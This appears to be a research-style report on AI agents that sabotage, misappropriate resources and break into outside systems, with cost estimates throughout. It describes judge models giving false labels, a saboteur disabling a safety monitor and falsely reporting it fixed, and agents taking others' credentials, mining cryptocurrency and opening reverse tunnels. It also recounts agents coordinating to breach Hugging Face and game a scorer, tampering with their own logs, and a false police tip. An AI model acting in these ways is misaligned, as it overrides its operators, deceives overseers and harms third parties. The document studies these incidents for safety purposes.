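| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |

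DeepSeek V4 altered the records for Marcus every time, but it overrode the research team in eight runs. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that obeys in one setting will obey in another, or that an obedient model is safe for the whole organisation.

Lynch and colleagues also tested models as judges. AI developers increasingly have models label other models' behaviour, and use the labels for training or monitoring. The researchers chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judge had to label whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant."

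The researchers varied what they told the judge about how the label would be used. When they said that a non-compliant label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When they said instead that a compliant label would discourage compliance in future models, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged that the model had refused, then argued for the false label because of its consequences.

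Models from other developers made far fewer of these errors, with GPT-5.5 at 11.1%. But the researchers chose topics that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other topics might produce a different ranking. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it declined to give one. When the researchers kept the original definition and added an option to decline, Claude judges mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of attempts.

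In these cases the developer loses an accurate measurement, and that loss is much harder to notice than a missing database. Lynch and colleagues worry that a research agent might sabotage a training run and that a judge who shares the agent's objection might not report it. They found the two behaviours separately, and mainly in different developers' models.

### Training saboteurs to test an audit

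In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic and then tested whether the company's checks on new models would catch them.

Researchers took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal knowledge of Anthropic and instructed it to sabotage the company's work. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts, and trained new models on the rest. These models learned to sabotage Anthropic without any instruction.

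The team trained three sabotaging models this way. They trained one on examples of blatant sabotage, such as deleting test data, and two on examples of subtler sabotage, such as recommending permissions that wouldn't work. They also trained one of those two on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic because of the company's unethical behaviour. They did not train any of the three to evade an audit. For comparison, they added two benign models.

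An automated auditor tested the five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur disabled the monitor's detection of deception and self-preservation and reported that the problem was fixed.

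The automated auditor's overall report identified only the blatant saboteur, so a developer that read nothing else would have missed the other two, although they weren't trying to hide. The auditor had flagged individual transcripts from both, but this evidence got lost in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed some erratic behaviour. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

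The benign models were more erratic than the models Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to find. The audit would be much less reassuring about a model that recognised the test and behaved well until its release.

### From simulations to real use

Simulations can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and sometimes what triggers it. The experiment with judges is good evidence of a trigger, because the transcripts stayed the same and only the stated use of the label changed. But simulations can't show how often the behaviour happens in real workplaces.

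Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, and developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's rate of 11 covert cases in 20 runs therefore comes from a scenario chosen partly because Gemini behaved badly in it. The number of runs is also small, so a model that shows no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16% in the same scenario, by the researchers' statistical method.

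Models may also suspect that they are being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to show whether suspicion made a difference.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort results in either direction. The model might do something drastic because it thinks nobody real will be hurt, or behave well because it thinks somebody is watching. In another experiment that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to recognise tests, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Monitoring real work mostly avoids this problem, but it misses any sabotage that the monitor can't recognise.

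### Why damage to safety research costs less at first

An operator has good reason to prevent sabotage of its ordinary work, because it soon bears much of the loss itself. The loss is also usually easy to see, because software stops working or customers complain that their bookings are missing. PocketOS's founder noticed within minutes, and Amazon added safeguards even though it considered its outage minor.

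Operators get less warning when the sabotaged work is safety research. A false result can go unchallenged for years, because a safeguard that doesn't work looks much like one that hasn't yet had anything to stop. In the simulated training run, the immediate loss was three hours of computing. If nobody had asked about the file, the team would have released a model that still contained something they believed they had removed.

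Suppose sabotage of a developer's main product would cost it $5 million in sales this month, while sabotage of a safety experiment would waste $100,000 of computing. Sabotaging the experiment would also create a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster several years later, and the developer would pay for 10% of that. A manager who looked only at this year's budget would spend up to $5 million to protect the product and up to $100,000 to protect the experiment. A manager who also counted the developer's future losses would spend up to $10.1 million to protect the experiment, but this would still leave out the $90 million of expected harm to others.

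Damage to safety research need not be deliberate. Mowshowitz argues that the accidental corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline in July 2026 had much the same effect as tampering with safety research.

The developer's incentives to prevent sabotage are probably stronger than the example suggests. The same agents often work on products and on safety research, so monitoring that protects one can also protect the other. Developers also have commercial reasons to want their training methods to work. But this overlap between commercial and safety interests is greatest for crude sabotage. Finding a subtle flaw in an experiment may require another researcher to repeat the experiment, which costs money even if the original result was correct.

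### Misaligned AI as an insider risk

Companies and governments already have ways to deal with people who harm an organisation from within. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that government agencies and their contractors should apply the same approach to AI. Most of these researchers work at Apollo Research, which studies AI misalignment. They use a US government definition, under which insider risk is the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly," to harm national security.

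AI models increasingly have that access. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US defence department has put models on classified networks, and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that models won't necessarily behave this way in real use. Most existing rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel," so they may not cover an AI model with the same access as a human analyst.

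They recommend testing models under the conditions in which an agency will use them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past both. This approach is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the model's motive. A token that could only change web domains would have protected PocketOS's database whether the agent was careless or hostile.

Restricting what an agent can send may not prevent a disclosure if the agent can influence its colleagues. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered that its company was apparently publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. It then gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee and drafted a question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

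Pistillo and colleagues go too far, however, when they call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Employees can lose their jobs or go to prison, and this deters some of them. We have little reason to expect the threat of shutdown to deter an AI in the same way. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a Gemini agent was told to shut down and first copied its memory files to a public website.

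Human insiders also differ from one another, so a security officer is unlikely to share a suspect's exact views. A thousand copies of one model may all have the same flaw, and the model monitoring them may have it too. This makes it more important to use different models as monitors and to have people read some of the transcripts.

In other respects an AI is easier to investigate than a person. Researchers can put a model through hundreds of staged emergencies and read its private reasoning in each one, much as Treutlein and colleagues did with their saboteur models. No employer could do this with a job applicant. The results also apply to every copy of the model, provided it behaves the same way outside the test.

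Agents can also act faster than human insiders. Insider programmes try to identify people who are moving towards a harmful act and intervene before they reach it, but the PocketOS agent's deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab adds that a person who realises they have made a mistake will stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. However, he works for the company whose system carried out the deletion, and plenty of people also try to hide their mistakes. Railway's 48-hour delay is useful either way, because it gives a person time to notice the deletion and reverse it.

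## Taking the operator's computing power, credentials and money

An agent can also harm its operator without destroying anything, by taking computing power, credentials or money that nobody meant it to have. It may need them to finish a task, be competing with another agent for them, or be collecting things that would help with almost any goal. The motive affects how much the operator loses and how easily the operator notices.

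### Credentials that help to finish a task

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Such a token works like a password, so a program that holds one can act from its owner's account. Anthropic had seen the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, do similar things during trial use inside the company before releasing it, and its *Sabotage Risk Report* lists "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" among the findings.

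Papirus's *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* describes two of these cases. In one, the model had to submit a change to shared code on GitHub but wasn't logged in. It searched the system, found another person's token and used that instead of asking the user for a login. In the other, it needed to read an internal knowledge base but had no tool for it, so it took a token for the messaging service Slack and used it to message an automated account.

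Anthropic attributes such behaviour to "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks", which fits both cases. The operator gets the work it asked for and pays nothing extra at first. But its records now attribute the agent's change to a colleague, and somebody has to cancel the token and check what else the agent did with it. Further losses depend on what the token allows. The operator might lose an afternoon if the token can only read a knowledge base, but PocketOS's token could delete storage volumes.

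Anthropic changed its coding tool to reduce this behaviour, and found that instructions helped when the model was writing code but not when it was operating a computer through the screen, as a person would.

The same motive could lead an agent to spend its operator's money. An agent preparing a market report might find a company card number in an old invoice and use it to buy a $4,000 data set. The operator would probably object less than if the money had gone to a stranger, because the data improves the report.

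### Competition between agents

Anthropic has reported that agents running Claude Mythos 5 stopped the processes of rival agents that shared their working directory. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a similar conflict in one of Anthropic's tests. Three groups of Claude agents on the same virtual machine each had instructions to convert a system from Python into a different programming language. They began attacking one another to get workspace.

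An agent can behave like this without having winning as a goal. If its job is to produce a version in the Go language, and another program keeps replacing its files, stopping that program is a quick way to finish. ThaiCERT blames conflicting instructions and a lack of strict controls, which seems right. That explanation also means the test gives little information about agents with compatible jobs.

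Sometimes the operator gives the model a competitive goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a simulation in which the testing company Andon Labs told models to maximise profits. In that simulation, an early version of Mythos Preview used substantially more aggressive business practices than two earlier Claude models.

When agents working for the same operator fight each other, that operator pays for all of them. If three agents have each done ten hours of work and one destroys the work of the other two, the operator loses twenty hours of work and gains only the use of a folder. The operator will probably notice, because two of the jobs it ordered will not be delivered.

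### ROME and the mining of cryptocurrency

Money, computing power and access are useful for very different goals, so an AI system might try to get them whatever its goal is. Safety researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects this idea to ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with Alibaba. Cryptocurrency mining means running calculations that earn digital currency, so an agent could use its operator's processors to get money it can spend. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) calls such currency a pathway into the economy for AI agents.

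*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper on how it built ROME, briefly describes the incident. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary fault or an outside attacker. But the violations kept returning at irregular times and in several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to it.

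In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. A firewall mostly blocks incoming connections, but this kind of tunnel starts from the inside, so it can let an outside computer send commands past the firewall. The researchers also found that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

The paper describes processors being diverted from training to mine cryptocurrency, although Semafor reported only an attempt. The researchers responded by building training examples of safe behaviour. Axios reported that they also tightened the model's restrictions, and that neither they nor Alibaba immediately answered its questions.

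The paper omits details that would help in judging the case, including the number of processors, how long they mined, what this cost, who controlled the account that received the currency, and the logs themselves. The timing makes an unrelated intruder unlikely, but an agent that installed a software package with a hidden mining program would produce much the same pattern. It is also unclear which model was responsible. The paper attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but describes the incident in its section on collecting training data, some of which was generated by other models, including Claude.

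The motive is even less certain. The paper calls the events "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools, but "instrumental" suggests a means to an end, and "side effects" suggests that the agent wasn't aiming at them. The account is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent's actions led to mining on its operator's processors, but weak evidence that any agent was trying to make money.

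Developers can check whether their training would reward such a motive. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an earlier Claude model score every training task from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage seeking power or resources. The scoring failed for a few tasks, and none of the others scored above 18. Mowshowitz, writing about a later version of this check, objects that it assumes the model will do each task as intended. If a task is impossible as written, the model may learn to look for resources outside it, and the task description would not show this.

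### The cost of a week's computing

Since the paper gives no figures for ROME, the ones here are assumptions. Suppose an agent diverts 100 processors for a week, and each would cost $3 an hour to rent. The direct bill is

100 × 168 hours × $3 = $50,400.

Suppose these processors belong to a training run that uses 10,000. If the run continues with 1% less computing power, the operator has to make up 16,800 processor-hours later, which also costs $50,400. This is the same loss measured in another way, so the operator should count it only once.

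If the operator halts the run for two days to investigate, leaving all 10,000 processors idle costs $1.44 million, almost 29 times the direct bill. If releasing the model two days late also loses $1 million a day in profit, the delay costs $3.44 million in total.

The direct bill is usually small because an hour of computing has a market price, and an agent can't take many processors for long before somebody notices. The New Claw Times (2026) reported that Anthropic leased a cluster of more than 220,000 processors in May 2026. At $3 per processor-hour, a cluster of that size would cost about $111 million a week, and the 100 diverted processors would account for less than 0.05% of that. An agent would have to take about 99,000 processors to run up a $50 million bill in a week, and the people whose jobs had stopped would soon complain.

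Investigating the theft properly costs the operator millions of dollars, far more than the $50,400 cost of ignoring it. An operator that considered only cost would therefore block the mining traffic and let the run continue, without finding out why the agent had started mining.

### When the loss falls on somebody else

ROME's mining harmed its operator because it used the operator's own processors. Laws against cryptojacking, the unauthorised use of computers for mining, don't obviously apply to such a case. TechRound quotes Forbes's remark that you cannot cryptojack yourself. If the agent had mined on another company's machines, the act would have been technically the same, but a third party would have paid for it. In July 2026, AI agents did use other companies' servers without permission.

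An operator that rents computing power usually bears the loss when its agent takes that power for its own use. If a firm rents 100 processors from a cloud company and its agent uses them to mine cryptocurrency, the firm still pays for them. Someone else bears the loss only when the agent takes capacity that another customer is paying for, or when the firm refuses to pay and the cloud company absorbs the cost.

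Resources other than computing power can belong to outsiders too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports a test by the security firm Aikido, which recreated an incident involving an Australian software developer. An agent running Opus 4.6 was given access to a simulated gym's booking system. It got around the limit on how early a member could book in nine of ten runs, and cancelled another member's reservation in two. In a real gym, that member would lose a place and the agent's user might gain one. The user would then have much less reason to stop the agent than an operator whose own computing power the agent had taken.

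Diverted processors can also cause harm beyond the bill if they run unmonitored copies of a model, which is a rogue internal deployment. If each of the 100 processors can run ten copies, the bill is still $50,400, but 1,000 agents are working for a week without supervision. If that raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by even 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm is $1 million, about twenty times the bill, and most of it falls on people other than the operator.

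Anthropic accidentally came close to having agents take its computing power. Mowshowitz recounts a case from the company's August report in which an employee, whose use of AI wasn't monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task. The task included starting more agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed only when the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by mistake. No agent had stolen anything, since the employee had asked for the new agents. But unmonitored agents that left other people's jobs alone might have run for much longer.

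### Misappropriation as an early sign

A $50,400 theft would justify an expensive investigation if it were an early sign of worse behaviour. It could be such a sign if the same tendency will do more damage elsewhere, or if the model has a hidden goal that it will later pursue in more harmful ways.

There is some evidence that the habit carries over from testing and training to real use. Opus 4.6 took tokens in Anthropic's pre-release trial, and later used a token to delete PocketOS's database. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access when something blocked it, and Anthropic considers this related to what the model did in real use. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic thought such overeagerness was unlikely to contribute to any of the pathways to catastrophe it considered. But by April 2026, after early versions of Mythos Preview had taken excessive measures to finish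 tasks, Anthropic considered the tendency relevant to some of those pathways.

All this comes from one developer's models, however. People also gave each new model more work and more access, so the damage would have grown even if the habit had stayed equally common.

The evidence for a hidden aim is weaker. Anthropic found no sign of one in Opus 4.6. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this model was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. When Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises in 2026, each incident involved a single copy, and Anthropic saw no attempt to coordinate with other copies.

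Theft is also a poor test for hidden aims, because models without them take things too. Suppose 1% of models have a dangerous hidden aim. In testing, 90% of these take resources they shouldn't, and so do 30% of the rest. A model that takes resources then has a 2.9% chance of having the aim:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.029.

This is almost three times the original 1%, which could justify an investigation, but a theft would still be a false alarm 97% of the time. The result also depends on dangerous models being careless. Anthropic accepts that a model with a hidden aim might decide it could not risk getting caught. If only 10% of such models took resources in testing, a theft would lower the chance that the model was dangerous from 1% to about 0.3%.

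Concealment may be a better sign of a hidden aim than the theft is. Anthropic found no case in which Opus 4.6 seemed to be actively hiding its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview appeared to cover up excessive measures they had taken. Even that doesn't prove a hidden aim, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task also has a reason to hide a shortcut from anyone who might stop it.

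## Break-ins at other organisations

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI took control of servers belonging to another company, the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models and was testing them on its own computers, so it was both the developer and the operator, while Hugging Face was a third party. ROME's mining, by contrast, used its own operator's processors.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from May to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote and did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

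### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent is supposed to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

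Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

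OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but both restrictions failed. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have.

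About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them on 11 July, after one agent had found a way in. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The attack faded on 12 July, partly because it had done little to help with the test and partly because many of the agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

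### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target, so they did not need Hugging Face for the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the attack as an elaborate cover-up.

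OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The two explanations are compatible, since different agents may have wanted different things from Hugging Face. Under both, the agents were reward hacking to pass a test.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flags, so the ones they already had would have passed. The break-in therefore harmed Hugging Face without benefiting the agents. OpenAI did not benefit either, because a test that agents have cheated on is a poor measure of their ability. The break-in added nothing to B, the operator's benefit from carrying on, and OpenAI would have had no reason to let it continue if it had known.

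The agents don't seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents knew they were going beyond their task. Their instructions told them to use only the intended weakness. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

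Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in.

These break-ins are comparable to a knowing breach of an instruction in the earlier example of the deleted archive, except that the property belongs to a stranger. A developer that screened these models for hostility to other companies would probably have found nothing wrong. It would have needed to test for a willingness to ignore other people's rights when a task gets difficult.

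### How far to trust the independent report

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement with the company excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security damage and how well OpenAI responded. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

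Wijk and colleagues had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that these cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week they studied. Some agents had tampered with the record of their own actions, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. All the tampering the researchers found consisted of small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out having missed subtler changes.

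A more serious problem is that nobody could read all this material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also couldn't question the research model that led the attack.

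OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. Because OpenAI drew partly on their work, agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks.

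The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, because they come from counting. The agents' motives are less certain, because the evidence for them is mostly excerpts that an AI chose. Wijk and colleagues worry that these excerpts make the agents' reasoning look better than it was, so the agents may have been more deceptive than the report suggests.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents on the package server, which supplies them with software. An internal team noticed the messages in late May, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test. They saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board but advised that the test didn't need to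 stop.

On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package server. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff repaired the server, and security testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not realise how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

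At this point, the only damage OpenAI could see was to itself, and it was fairly small. Suppose that stopping the tests would have cost OpenAI $1 million in delays, while continuing carried a 50% chance of another outage, costing OpenAI $200,000, and a 5% chance of a break-in, costing another company $30 million. If OpenAI expected to pay for none of the other company's loss, its expected loss from continuing would be $100,000, so it would continue. The expected loss to everyone would be $1.6 million, so stopping would be better overall.

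An operator could make this choice because it doesn't care about outsiders or because it hasn't thought of the break-in. OpenAI's account suggests the second reason. Making an operator pay for harm to others doesn't directly prevent this kind of error, but it gives the operator more reason to consider what an odd alert might lead to.

OpenAI also ran these tests without the monitoring that covered most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had to switch off the safeguards that block hacking to measure how well the models could hack, but it could still have monitored the tests, since monitoring doesn't have to limit what a model does.

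### Who lost what

The losses fell on at least five groups.

| Bearer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Users of Hugging Face | Agents copied private data and reposted some of it publicly |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Agents took over the customer's application and used it as a base for the attack |
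| A user of an unnamed storage service | Agents kept credentials and other files in the user's account |
| OpenAI | The package server crashed, and agents later gained full control of a research cluster |

Modal and the storage service each had a customer who was harmed, but neither company's own systems appear to have been breached. HRD's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident* reports that the agents used four accounts on four other services in all. In two of the accounts, they only read information. The account holders had little to do with the test, and some may never have heard of ExploitGym.

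OpenAI suffered the first loss when its package server crashed on 4 July. But the attack that followed harmed Hugging Face before it harmed OpenAI's research cluster. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and gained full control of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July.

This order matters because OpenAI discovered the harm to Hugging Face through the agents' later attack on OpenAI. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, and a day later the company connected its agents to the break-in. Hugging Face might eventually have made the connection itself, since its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

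OpenAI's later costs were probably much larger than the cost of the crash. It rebuilt the cluster, stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and paused some training of models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run for such models was still on hold in late August. Most of these costs came from OpenAI's decision to respond. An operator that quietly repaired its servers would have avoided many of them, at least until it faced lawsuits or publicity.

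### Notices to more than 100 organisations

After July, OpenAI searched its records for other cases. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September and expected to notify more. OpenAI notifies third parties when its models may have bypassed security controls, impaired an online service or affected a website in some other way.

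OpenAI's review also covers minor abuse similar to spam, and in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* a spokesperson says that OpenAI had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident. But the 100 notices show how many outsiders one operator's agents can affect without a person directing them to.

In one of the more serious cases, in June, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. When it couldn't get them in the normal way, it got into a non-public part of the country's Medicare statistics service. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* says the agent accessed internal files but no individual patient records.

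This agent was allowed to search the internet, so it did not need to break out of anything. It got around restrictions that belonged to the Australian government. Its task was ordinary research and involved no hacking, so the case is harder to dismiss as the product of a security test with the safeguards off.

### Websites that agents used as notice boards

Agents also left messages for each other on public websites. The best-known case is DSEwiki, a wiki for German software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a research group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by agents there. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

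A timeline by blogger Simon Willison shows that a human moderator cleaned up the first posts on 2 June. Two weeks later, agents began a week-long burst of about 13,000 edits. When they noticed somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they started saving copies under names at the end of the alphabet. One person would need about 47 hours to delete 17,000 posts at ten seconds each.

Researchers then found similar traces elsewhere. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a high school teacher's chemistry site, which agents edited almost 30 times between May and July. Agents also reused other people's access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI site. Reuters (2026) reports more than 10 newly discovered sites, based on six independent investigations. It says that using the sites for messages was not hacking and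 in some ways resembled spam.

It is less certain who ran the agents on some of the smaller sites. OpenAI has acknowledged what happened on the German wiki, and has said that some of its agents modified outside websites that then needed cleaning up. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one researcher found further sites by having his own AI agent search for signs of the same activity. Such a match is a reasonable lead but doesn't prove that OpenAI ran the agents.

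Nearly all of this harm is externalised. A volunteer who spends a weekend deleting posts has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer and may not know whom to blame. If agents cost 1,000 site owners $500 each in time, the total is $500,000, and the operator may well pay none of it. A single company that lost $500,000 would be much more likely to bring a claim.

### Tests left connected to the internet

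Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, but with a different cause. In each case, a security test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet had been left connected by mistake. All three companies were working with the same testing firm, Irregular.

During testing, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased Anthropic research model got into the live systems of three organisations. In one case, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

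In May 2026, one of Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and changed something there. Meta has not named the company or said what the model changed. Tom's Guide reports both cases and says The Information identified Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1.

If a model is told to attack a simulated company and attacks a real one because somebody left a connection open, it may simply believe it is still in the simulation. This is much weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents got around restrictions and many recognised that their target was real and off limits. Anthropic still called its models' actions misaligned, and a careful agent should have grown suspicious when its supposedly fictional target had a working website and real data.

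Tom's Guide contrasts OpenAI, whose agents worked around their restrictions, with the other three companies, whose tests were badly configured. This is a fair summary of the main incidents, but OpenAI has had configuration problems too. In a separate notice, OpenAI says that its models reached the public internet during tests run by two outside partners, because of both the test settings and the models' growing abilities. Better models may find gaps in a test that earlier models would have missed, so the two causes could become harder to separate.

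The cause of a break-in affects how it can be prevented. A testing firm can check its connections before every test, which is less work than dealing with a break-in. Preventing break-ins by agents that look for ways around restrictions is harder, because it means changing how the agents behave or building restrictions that withstand a determined search. Whatever the cause, a company whose records have been altered has to investigate, change its passwords and work out what the agent saw.

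Outside testing also makes it less clear who the operator is. If Irregular ran the agents and could have stopped them, it was the operator, and the AI company was only the developer. If the AI company could also have stopped them, both were operators, and each might have expected the other to check the connection. When several developers use the same testing firm, a mistake in how it sets up its tests can recur across their tests. The three companies' cases at Irregular affected as many as seven outside organisations.

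### A false tip to the police

A model can harm a third party without a break-in. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a public website that invites such tips. It wrote as though it were a person with information about the case. According to FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*, this happened during an automated test that involved interacting with random websites.

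The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators and did no serious damage. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* adds that the police found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person who matched the description.

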